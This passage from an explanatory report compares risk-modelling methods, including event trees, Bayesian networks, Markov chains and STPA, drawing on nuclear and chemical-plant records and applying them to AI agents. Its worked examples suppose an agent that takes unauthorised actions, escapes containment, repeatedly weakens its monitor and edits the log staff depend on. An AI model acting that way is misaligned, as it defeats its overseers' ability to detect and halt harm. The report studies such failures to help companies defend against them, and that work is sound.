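| The eruption is of this size | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The flow reaches the town | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Juan is still there | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The flow kills him | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All of these | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The larger eruption is a third as likely as the smaller one, but its flow is about nine times as likely to reach the town, so it adds about three times as much to Juan's risk. A tree with one branch for "eruption" would average the two and not show this difference.

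The extra branches overlap because one eruption can produce both a pyroclastic flow and a fall of ash, so adding up the results at the ends of these branches counts some deaths twice. Newhall and Hoblitt advise going back to yes-or-no questions at those steps to get an exact total, but this makes the tree much larger.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built deadlines into its trees for NUREG-1150, a study of five nuclear plants. The study's appendix *An Example Risk Calculation* follows one accident at the Surry plant, in which outside power fails and the emergency generators do not start. If the backup cooling also failed, the water would drop below the top of the fuel after about an hour. Restarting the cooling takes half an hour, so power would have to return within 30 minutes. In this accident, however, a steam-driven pump keeps cooling the reactor until its tank runs dry after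 about an hour. That moves the deadline to one hour, and the chance of missing it is 0.44.

A second tree, the accident progression event tree, covers what happens after the fuel is uncovered. In this tree, the analysts could separate degrees of failure. For example, three experts estimated the probabilities of different leak rates from a coolant pump, whereas a two-way tree would have had only two branches, leak and no leak.

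### How fast the tree grows

Five barriers in a row give 2⁵ = 32 paths if each barrier has two states, 3⁵ = 243 if each has three, and 4⁵ = 1,024 if each has four. Each new branch needs a probability, although the last one at every branch point is one minus the sum of the others. The number of estimates depends on how much earlier barriers affect later ones.

| States per barrier | Paths | Estimates if each barrier depends on all earlier ones | Estimates if each depends only on the one before | Estimates if all are independent |
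|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 243 | 242 | 26 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 51 | 15 |

The NRC's analysts kept their event trees manageable by grouping accidents between stages of the analysis. They put accidents that had left the plant in a similar condition into one group, then followed the group instead of each accident. At Surry, they ended with 52 groups of radioactive releases. This works as long as the accidents in a group would continue in similar ways.

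Another way to avoid hundreds of estimates is to do without numerical probabilities, which can make sense where the branches are people's decisions, such as whether a government restricts a company after a breach. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) builds on a method that the game theorist Reinhard Selten developed with Amos Perlmutter for international crises. Experts list the actors and what each wants, fears, believes and could do. They rate these on ordered scales, such as 0 to 5 for a fear, and describe likelihoods in words. The analyst can then look for the most likely path through the tree. Working backward from the end states gives a second path, the one the actors would follow if each chose what it preferred and expected the others to do the same. If the two paths differ, the experts can discuss why. But without numerical probabilities, a company cannot use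 the method to calculate how much harm a better monitor would prevent.

### A curve of losses at each end state

An analyst can also keep the two-way branches and replace the single cost at the end of a branch with a distribution of costs. The company in the worked example puts the cost of uncontained harm at $100,000 and expects 0.435 cases a year. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of cases cost $20,000, 9 per cent cost $300,000 and 1 per cent cost $5.5 million. The average is still $100,000 and the expected loss is still $43,500 a year, but the risk is very different because a single case can cost 55 times the average.

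| At least one case in a year that costs more than | If every case costs $100,000 | If costs vary |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 35% | 35% |
| $50,000 | 35% | 4.3% |
| $1 million | 0 | 0.4% |

The last column is a small version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. A company that could not survive a $5 million loss needs to see the bottom row, which is lost if the table is reduced to a single average cost.

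Newhall and Hoblitt provide such curves for volcanoes, drawn from records of past eruptions. For example, one in five moderately large eruptions drops at least 6 cm of ash 30 km downwind. Some roofs can collapse under 5 cm of wet ash, so an official can compare the curve with the strength of local buildings. *Forecasting tephra fallout with an event tree*, a teaching exercise, warns that the geological record may favour large eruptions because their deposits survive better. Records of AI incidents may well have the same bias, because small losses seldom make the news.

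The NRC drew 200 curves for Surry, one for each set of sampled inputs. The steepness of a curve shows how much the harm varies from accident to accident, and the spread between curves shows how unsure the analysts were.

Murray and colleagues want their AI risk models to give the chance that a year's damage exceeds a stated sum. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) suggests a method for when nobody has data on AI losses. The analyst borrows the loss distribution of a similar process without AI, such as mechanical picking in a warehouse, and mixes in a small probability of an extreme loss. Real data replace the borrowed distribution as they arrive. The method is weakest for extreme losses, because specialists have to guess their probability and size, and estimates of rare catastrophes depend almost entirely on that guess.

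Perrier also describes two ways to reduce a curve to one number. The value at risk at 95 per cent is the loss that 95 per cent of cases stay within, which is $300,000 in the example. The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is $1.34 million. If the very worst cases cost $50 million each, the value at risk would not change but the expected shortfall would rise to over $10 million, so the expected shortfall is the safer summary where catastrophes matter.

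### Turning a tree into a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node with any number of states, and an arrow joins two nodes only if the first affects the probabilities of the second. Leaving out the other arrows reduces the number of estimates needed. In the table of path counts, four states per barrier needed 1,023 estimates if each barrier depended on all the earlier ones, but only 51 if each depended on just the one before it.

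*Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (Bearfield and Marsh, 2005) gives rules for converting an event tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a node with one state for each outcome, and one more node holds the end states. The analyst draws arrows from each event to all later events and to the end-state node. The analyst then deletes any arrow between two events if the earlier outcome doesn't change the later event's probabilities, and any arrow to the end-state node if the event doesn't affect where the path ends. The network gives the same end-state probabilities as the tree.

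Bearfield and Marsh converted an event tree for derailments on an urban railway into a Bayesian network. The tree had seven yes-or-no events, such as whether the carriages fell over and whether another train hit them, and led to twelve kinds of accident. The network had only one arrow between events, from the carriages falling over to the train hitting a structure beside the line. The event tree contained that dependence too, but a reader had to compare probabilities on different branches to find it. Bearfield and Marsh had met inexperienced users who did not know that the probabilities in an event tree were conditional. They recommend drawing both diagrams, because the tree shows more clearly which combinations of events lead to which accident.

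The original study needed separate trees for six kinds of location, including open track, tunnels and bridges. Local conditions affected only the choice of numbers. Bearfield and Marsh added those conditions as nodes. *Generalizing event trees using Bayesian networks* (Marsh and Bearfield, 2008) later described how one general model could replace the separate trees. An AI company could likewise use one model for agents with different tools and permissions.

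A bow-tie converts in a similar way. Threats, barriers, the top event and the consequences become nodes, and a barrier that protects several lines appears once, with an arrow to each. The network can also include a cause that weakens barriers on both sides of the diagram, which the bow-tie could not show. Suppose the company in the example spends a fifth of the year rushing a release.

| | Rushed | Normal | Average over the year |
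|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check fails | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Review misses a wrong configuration | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Monitor and staff fail | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| Outside defences fail | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Top events in that part of the year | 6 | 4 | 10 in total |
| Uncontained harms in that part of the year | 0.621 | 0.114 | 0.735 in total |

The averages are the same as in the original bow-tie, but the total rises from 0.435 to 0.735 harms a year because the barriers are weak at the same time. The company can also use the network to reason from a harm back to the conditions in which it occurred. If it knows only that an uncontained harm has occurred, the probability that it happened during a rush is 0.621/0.735, or 84 per cent.

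### Networks for AI risk

Most AI companies' safety policies also use a two-way branch, treating a model as risky above some level of capability and safe below it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing this branch with a Bayesian network. The network's final node might have four states, from "low" to "intolerable", each with a probability that changes as evidence comes in.

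Their case study is on phishing. One node, for how much AI increases the volume of attacks, has four states. Other nodes could cover how convincing the messages are and how well filters work. The evidence for such nodes varies in kind and quality. In one experiment, an automated system that researched its targets got 54 per cent of them to click, about as many as human experts did and far more than the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Recorded phishing attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but that count includes attacks made without AI. The case study shows how to choose variables and find evidence for them, but does not propose a definitive threshold.

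A team can add expert opinion to such a network as imaginary observations. If a specialist thinks a filter misses 10 per cent of messages and the team gives this opinion the weight of 20 trials, it counts as 2 misses in 20. If the filter then misses 16 of 80 real messages, the estimate becomes 18 in 100. The opinion matters less as the team runs more tests.

Switching to a network does not automatically make it possible to record partial success. AI risk networks often still use two-state nodes, as the threshold paper acknowledges, because extra states make the probability tables larger. A three-state node with five three-state parents needs 486 probability estimates.

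The arrows also cannot form a loop. Jackson and colleagues list this among the limits of standard networks in their report on the workshop of 22 experts. An agent that weakens its monitor can create such a loop, because each weakening makes the next one easier. The usual extension is to copy the nodes for each hour or day, with arrows running from one copy to the next. This is feasible but requires many more estimates.

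For a process that only moves among a few conditions, a Markov chain is simpler. It lists the possible states and the probability of moving from each state to every other in one step. Perrier suggests states such as normal operation, partial failure, major failure and repair. Suppose an agent weakens a working monitor on 2 per cent of days, and staff restore a weakened one on 10 per cent of days. In the long run, the monitor is weakened 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or one-sixth, of the time. If the monitor misses 10 per cent of unauthorised actions when it works and 70 per cent when weakened, it misses 20 per cent on average, twice the rate the company would measure in a test of a working monitor. The probabilities in a simple Markov chain depend only on the present state, so modelling an agent that learns from each attempt would require extra states.

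### Merging situations with the same future

A staged tree is an event tree that marks the places where the same probabilities apply. Shrinking it produces a *chain event graph*, which mathematicians created to overcome some of the event tree's shortcomings (*A Separation Theorem for Chain Event Graphs*, 2015).

In the example with prompt, late and missing alarms, staff halt the run with probability 0.95 after either a prompt or a late alarm. These two situations are in the same *stage*, meaning that the next step has the same probabilities, but their futures differ because a late halt costs more. Once nobody has halted the run, the outside defences fail with probability 0.3 and the possible costs are the same, whether the alarm was prompt, late or missing. The three situations just before the outside defences are therefore in the same *position*, which *The causal manipulation of chain event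 graphs* (2007) defines by what may happen next, regardless of how the process got there. Merging the three reduces the branch points from six to four, and the number of probabilities to estimate falls from seven to four.

Merging situations helps most on paths with few records, such as a late alarm followed by a failure to halt. If the outside defences perform the same after every kind of alarm, the company can use all its records to estimate a single failure rate. If they fail more often after a missed alarm, merging hides the dependence that raised the harm from 0.435 to 0.935 a year.

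Chain event graphs also suit processes in which some events occur only on certain paths. A Bayesian network needs an artificial state such as "not called on" for staff who received no alarm, whereas a chain event graph leaves the step out. *Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability* (2020) uses them instead of Bayesian networks for maintenance logs, in which engineers describe failures as chains of events. *Hierarchical Causal Analysis of Natural Languages on a Chain Event Graph* (2021) applies them to part of an electrical transformer and gives the graph two ends, "failed" and "not yet failed". An AI company could use the "not yet failed" end for containments that have held so far.

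Somebody has to decide which situations to treat as alike, and the number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of barriers. With five two-way barriers, the last barrier alone can be reached in 16 situations, which can be grouped in about 10.5 billion ways. Software can search for a good grouping if there are enough data, but with few records, a handful of new incidents may change the result.

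### Letting a simulation decide the timing

In all of these diagrams, the analyst decides the order of events beforehand, whereas in a *dynamic event tree* a simulation determines it. The simulation runs the accident until some condition is met, such as the pressure reaching the point where a valve should open. The program then splits the run into one copy for each possible outcome, gives each copy its probability and continues them separately. Nuclear engineers have connected such programs to MELCOR, which simulates severe reactor accidents.

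Suppose a simulated agent needs 12 minutes to do lasting damage. The monitor reads the log every 5 minutes and has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the problem at each reading, independently of the others. Staff need 4 minutes to halt the run. An alarm at 5 minutes leads to a halt at 9, but an alarm at 10 leads to a halt at 14, which is too late, so staff prevent the damage 70 per cent of the time. If they needed only 1 minute, an alarm at 10 minutes would also be soon enough, and they would prevent the damage 91 per cent of the time, even though the chance of recognising the problem at each reading is the same.

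The outside system can also change the timing. If it requires a second password and the agent therefore takes 20 minutes, even an alarm at 15 minutes leaves staff time to act, and they prevent the damage 97 per cent of the time. In an ordinary tree, the analyst would have to work out each of these cases separately and enter the result as a probability.

This method needs a simulator that people can trust. Reactor engineers can calculate how fast water boils away, but nobody has equations for how fast an AI agent breaks into a system. A company could run the agent in a copy of the real environment, though a model that recognises the copy may behave differently there. The number of runs also grows with every split, so the programs discard branches whose probability falls below a limit. As with the cut sets in the drilling model, a limit set too high can remove rare paths with the worst outcomes.

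### Is the extra detail worth it?

Participants in the workshop doubted that current data justify more complicated models. Detailed event trees and large networks can represent more of what happens, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that simpler models may be more stable and easier to interpret.

Suppose the company has three years of records, covering 30 unauthorised actions, and the alarm came late in 6 of them. The best estimate of the late-alarm rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss per action is then between roughly $7,000 and $13,000, a range almost as wide as the gap between the two-way trees' results of $5,710 and $11,890. The three-way tree has removed a known error, but with so few records its answer is about as uncertain as before. Thirty actions would be far too few for the 242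 estimates that five three-way barriers might need.

Workshop participants did not agree on which form suits which AI risk. There was more agreement that different questions need different models. A company that runs agents could reasonably divide the questions among models as follows.

| Question | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| How often does uncontained harm occur? | Two-way event tree |
| Would faster alarms save more than fewer missed ones? | Event tree with three outcomes at the alarm |
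| How likely is a loss the company could not survive? | Event tree with a loss curve at each end state |
| Does one cause weaken several barriers, and what does a new test result change? | Bayesian network |
| Which branches can share the same scarce records? | Staged tree or chain event graph |
| Will the halt come before the damage? | Dynamic event tree |
| What happens if staff keep restoring what the agent keeps weakening? | Markov chain |
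| How might governments and competitors react to an incident? | Scenario bundle analysis |

When a decision is expensive, the
 question behind it is worth modelling in two ways, such as with a two-way tree and a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where averaging several models, weighted by their past performance, gives better-calibrated predictions. AI risk models have no track record from which to set those weights. But if the tree and the network recommend different safeguards, the company can trace the disagreement to a particular assumption, such as whether the outside defences fail more often after a missed alarm, and test that assumption before spending the money.

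## How well have such analyses predicted accidents?

Nuclear engineers have used event trees for half a century, and chemical engineers have calculated accident risks for almost as long, so we can compare their predictions with some record. Core melts are rare but have happened, so predictions for reactors can be tested directly. For chemical plants, the best evidence comes from exercises in which several teams analysed the same site.

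### The review of 1978

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

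The reviewers found that the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably made reactors look safer than they were. It also gave operators no credit for improvising, which made reactors look more dangerous. When a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the emergency cooling in March 1975, the operators found other ways to keep the core covered with water. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

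Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They advised against relying on it for absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought the trees could show how an accident might unfold even where the data were poor. They accepted that no tree can be mathematically complete, so analysts must give good reasons for thinking that whatever they left out adds little to the risk. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already established.

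Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study's figures, agreed that the error bands were too narrow, by a factor of 13. But it estimated that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes a January 1979 statement in which the NRC said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

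### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open and let coolant escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and thought the system held too much water. They cut the flow, and about half the core melted.

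The study had given good warning in general terms. It had found that ordinary disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

The study did not foresee the details of the Three Mile Island accident. It had analysed two reactors of other designs, and its event trees mostly covered operators failing to do something necessary, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island turned down a safety system that was working. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has since argued that reactor risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

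By then, US reactors had run for about 430 years in total. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2 per cent. The presidential commission that investigated the accident nevertheless concluded from the study that the country should have expected such an accident within 400 reactor-years. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as an accident, since small leaks are much more common than complete core melts.

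### Learning from near misses

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned of the incident.

In 1979, prompted partly by the Lewis review, the NRC set up a programme to find what it calls accident precursors and calculate how close each came to damaging a core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken for some time. The analyst sets that pump's failure probability to 1 in the plant's model, leaves the probabilities for the working equipment unchanged, and recalculates. The result is the conditional probability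 of core damage, given what went wrong. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of how often cores will be damaged, even if none was damaged in the period studied.

Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka made the first such estimate for the NRC in 1982. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. That is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

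The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Three Mile Island alone, as one core melt in 430 reactor-years, gives a rate of 2.3 per thousand reactor-years, and it was among the few events that dominated the estimate. The nuclear industry objected that the analysts had given too little weight to other equipment and to operators' ability to recover. Plants also corrected many of the faults, so the early rate was a poor forecast, and precursor estimates for later years were much lower.

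### How many core melts?

People disagree about which core melts to count, so the count doesn't settle how well the analyses predicted accidents. By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, including about 3,600 in the United States.

| What counts | Number | One per |
|---|---|---|
| US core melts: Three Mile Island | 1 | 3,600 reactor-years |
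| Accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4,800 reactor-years |
| Reactors worldwide, with three at Fukushima | 5 | 2,900 reactor-years |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1, Lucens and twice at Saint-Laurent | 9 | 1,600 reactor-years |

All of these rates are higher than one in 20,000, but this does not prove the study wrong about the reactors it covered. If its figure had applied to every US reactor, the chance of at least one core melt in 3,600 reactor-years would have been about one in six. For the whole world, the same figure gives only about a 4 per cent chance of three or more separate accidents, but the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the rate look higher than it would after another decade without an accident.

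The three meltdowns at Fukushima should count as one accident when estimating how often accidents begin, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors. Estimates of the damage from an accident, however, should include all three, since they show that one tsunami can cause several meltdowns.

The study's figure was probably too low for reactors in general, but one US core melt isn't enough to tell by how much. The reviewers' complaint about the error bands has held up better than any single estimate. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, an interviewer asked Harold Lewis, who had chaired the review, whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure it. Lewis said that was exactly the case.

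### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams analyse the same ammonia plant. Their results differed greatly, but the exercise could not trace the causes in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). A second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find the causes of such differences.

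Seven experienced teams, each from a different organisation, studied the same ammonia store. They had the same documents, visited the site together, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on a set of common accidents to analyse. Six teams calculated frequencies. The table shows some of the results from *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002).

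| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck comes loose from its unloading arm | 0.00000015 | 0.0037 | 25,000 |
| Ship comes loose from its unloading arm | 0.0000041 | 0.0058 | 1,400 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 100 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 0.0000005 | 0.000013 | 26 |
| A 4-inch pipe breaks | 0.000059 | 0.00073 | 12 |

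For the truck, one team expected an accident about every 270 years and another about every 7 million years. The report's closing summary gives somewhat different ranges, with a ratio of 14,000 for the truck.

Many of the reasons the teams' results differed were mundane. For one feed pipe, teams included anywhere from 10 to 1,000 metres of its length. Some counted a pipe as in use all year, while others counted only the few hours when ammonia flowed through it. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same database. They disagreed about whether a second wall around the refrigerated tank would contain a leak.

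Estimates of how far away the gas could still kill if a ship's tank ruptured also varied, from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much ammonia would dissolve in the water. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any failure rate or gas model. This uncertainty could be greater for AI, because "the agent escapes" leaves much more room for interpretation than "the pipe breaks".

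In an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which the same report mentions, individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The Reactor Safety Study had the same flaw. A team's error ranges will seldom account for the different choices another competent team would have made.

### Better at ranking than at measuring

The teams agreed more about which accidents were likely than about how likely they were. All six that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four named the ship's unloading arm as the most likely place for an accident. All seven teams found the most important hazards, though their lists differed considerably in detail.

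The seventh team counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before each accident instead of calculating frequencies, much as a reader might with a bow-tie that has no numbers. Its ranking was nearly the reverse of the other teams'. It put the ship's arm among the least likely accidents and the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, because only one or two barriers stood in the way of the rupture. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good they are. A company that compares two bow-ties by counting their barriers could make the same mistake.

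Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, suggests that rankings may be more reliable than absolute figures because, when an analyst compares two options using the same method and assumptions, many of the errors affect both and partly cancel. The options must be alike, such as two routes for the same road. Comparing road with rail is harder because each needs its own model. An AI company's ranking of two versions of the same monitor is therefore probably more reliable than its comparison of a monitor with an international treaty.

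Later results were closer together. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of tools on an imaginary Dutch plant and found most results within a factor of ten of each other. It suggested that they would hardly get closer unless the law required everyone to follow the government's manuals. In *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, Pasman and Fabiano objected to prescribing a single model because, although it would reduce the user's influence, the resulting agreement would not make the answer more accurate.

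None of these exercises compared the estimates with accidents, so they tested agreement between teams but not accuracy. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) found much less research on the validity of such analyses than their wide use would suggest. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), a book on the method's scientific basis, concluded that such analyses do not in general meet its criteria for reliability and validity, although some do under certain conditions.

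### Do bow-ties prevent accidents?

There is even less evidence about bow-ties. Companies describe them as useful, but controlled comparisons of accident rates with and without them are hard to find. Shell and others adopted the method after Piper Alpha, when regulators and companies were also changing much else about offshore safety, so a later fall in accidents would not show that the diagrams caused it. Pasman and Fabiano could not judge how much ARAMIS, a European risk method built around bow-ties, improved on older methods because so few real cases had been published.

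A trial of whether bow-ties prevent accidents would have to be very large. Suppose a plant has a major accident once in 50 years on average, and bow-ties prevent a quarter of these accidents. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11,000 plant-years in each group, or 550 plants with bow-ties and 550 without for 20 years. Researchers could more easily test an intermediate result, such as whether plants with bow-ties find broken barriers sooner. For now, the main argument for bow-ties is that they are easy to understand.

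### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that methods which follow chains of failures miss accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact dangerously.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the landing legs gave a false signal when the legs jolted open high above the ground, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. In that account, the legs unfolded, the sensors detected movement, and the software ran as programmed, so an event tree that asked whether each of them worked would show three successes leading to a safe landing.

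Leveson's alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give, and what feedback they receive. The analyst then asks whether each command could be unsafe because nobody gives it, somebody gives it in the wrong situation, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst looks for the reasons this could happen, including a controller's mistaken picture of the process.

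Staff at the company testing an AI agent can give the command "halt the run". They might fail to give it, give it too late, give it when records are only half copied, or lift it before anybody has fixed the vulnerability the agent used. If their feedback comes from a log that the agent can edit, they may let the agent continue even though the monitor and the log are working as specified and the staff are following the company's instructions.

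### What each method finds

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the traditional methods found, as well as others. In some comparisons, a real accident had happened without the analysts knowing about it, and only STPA found its cause. These results are impressive, but Leveson and Thomas are reporting on their own method.

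Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues obtained a more mixed result in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019). They analysed a car's collision avoidance system using STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for working out how each part could fail and what would follow. Both methods found most types of hazard. FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more dangerous interactions. The study covered only one system, and FMEA is not an event tree method, so the result doesn't show whether STPA is better than event trees. It does count against the idea that either STPA or FMEA makes the other unnecessary.

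Once an analyst knows about the lander's false signal, an event tree can easily include it as a branch. Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against using trees to discover accidents than against using them to describe accidents somebody has already thought of. STPA can produce a long list of unsafe commands, but it gives no probabilities, so a company that can fix only three of them needs another way to choose. It therefore makes sense to search with STPA first and then calculate probabilities with a tree.

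Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations also combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees, because training produces a model whose internal logic nobody designed or fully understands.

### Testing AI estimates without a catastrophe

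Reactor analysts had one US core melt to learn from, while analysts of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable accident. Their lists of scenarios are also less complete, because nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose system may fail.

The total risk calculated from an incomplete list of scenarios is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. The Reactor Safety Study omitted some scenarios, yet if Science Applications was right, the study's total was still too high. An AI risk estimate based on an incomplete list could also be too high or too low.

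Analysts can learn from precursors before a catastrophe happens. Suppose the company's log for a year shows ten unauthorised actions. Staff halted eight in time, responded too late to the ninth, and never received an alarm for the tenth. The outside defences contained the last two, so the log records no harms. But if those defences fail three times in ten, the two near misses represent 0.6 expected harms. If the defences fail after 80 per cent of missed alarms and 30 per cent of late responses, the expected number rises to 1.1.

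Counting only the two kinds of near miss gives the right long-run average for this tree, 0.435 harms a year. The reactor programme's rule gives a long-run average of about 0.81, because it gives no credit for equipment that happened to work, since it might fail next time. Under that rule, each of the eight halted runs adds another 0.145 × 0.3 = 0.0435, and the total rises from 0.6 to about 0.95. This counts the same weakness twice, once when a barrier fails and again in the runs where it could have failed but did not. Critics of the reactor programme also objected to this double counting.

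The near misses cannot be used to test the 0.3 itself, because the rest of the path is still estimated from the tree. But a company can test the earlier branches directly by writing down its probabilities at the start of the year and comparing them with the log at the end. Suppose it expects the monitor to miss one action in ten, and the monitor misses five of the year's ten. If the estimate were right and the misses were independent, the chance of that result would be less than two in a thousand. The company would know within a year that its estimate for this branch was wrong, without waiting for a disaster.

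The growing record of agent incidents could help other companies do the same, but only if the reports include near misses and how many times one could have occurred. US reactor operators must report certain events to the NRC, and reactors change slowly over decades. A new AI model may make last year's failure rates obsolete, although a faulty network setting or an alarm that nobody acts on can outlast several models. For example, OpenAI's staff had looked into agents using an improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people had the warning in time, and a precursor analysis would have given them a reason to ask what else had to fail before an accident occurred.
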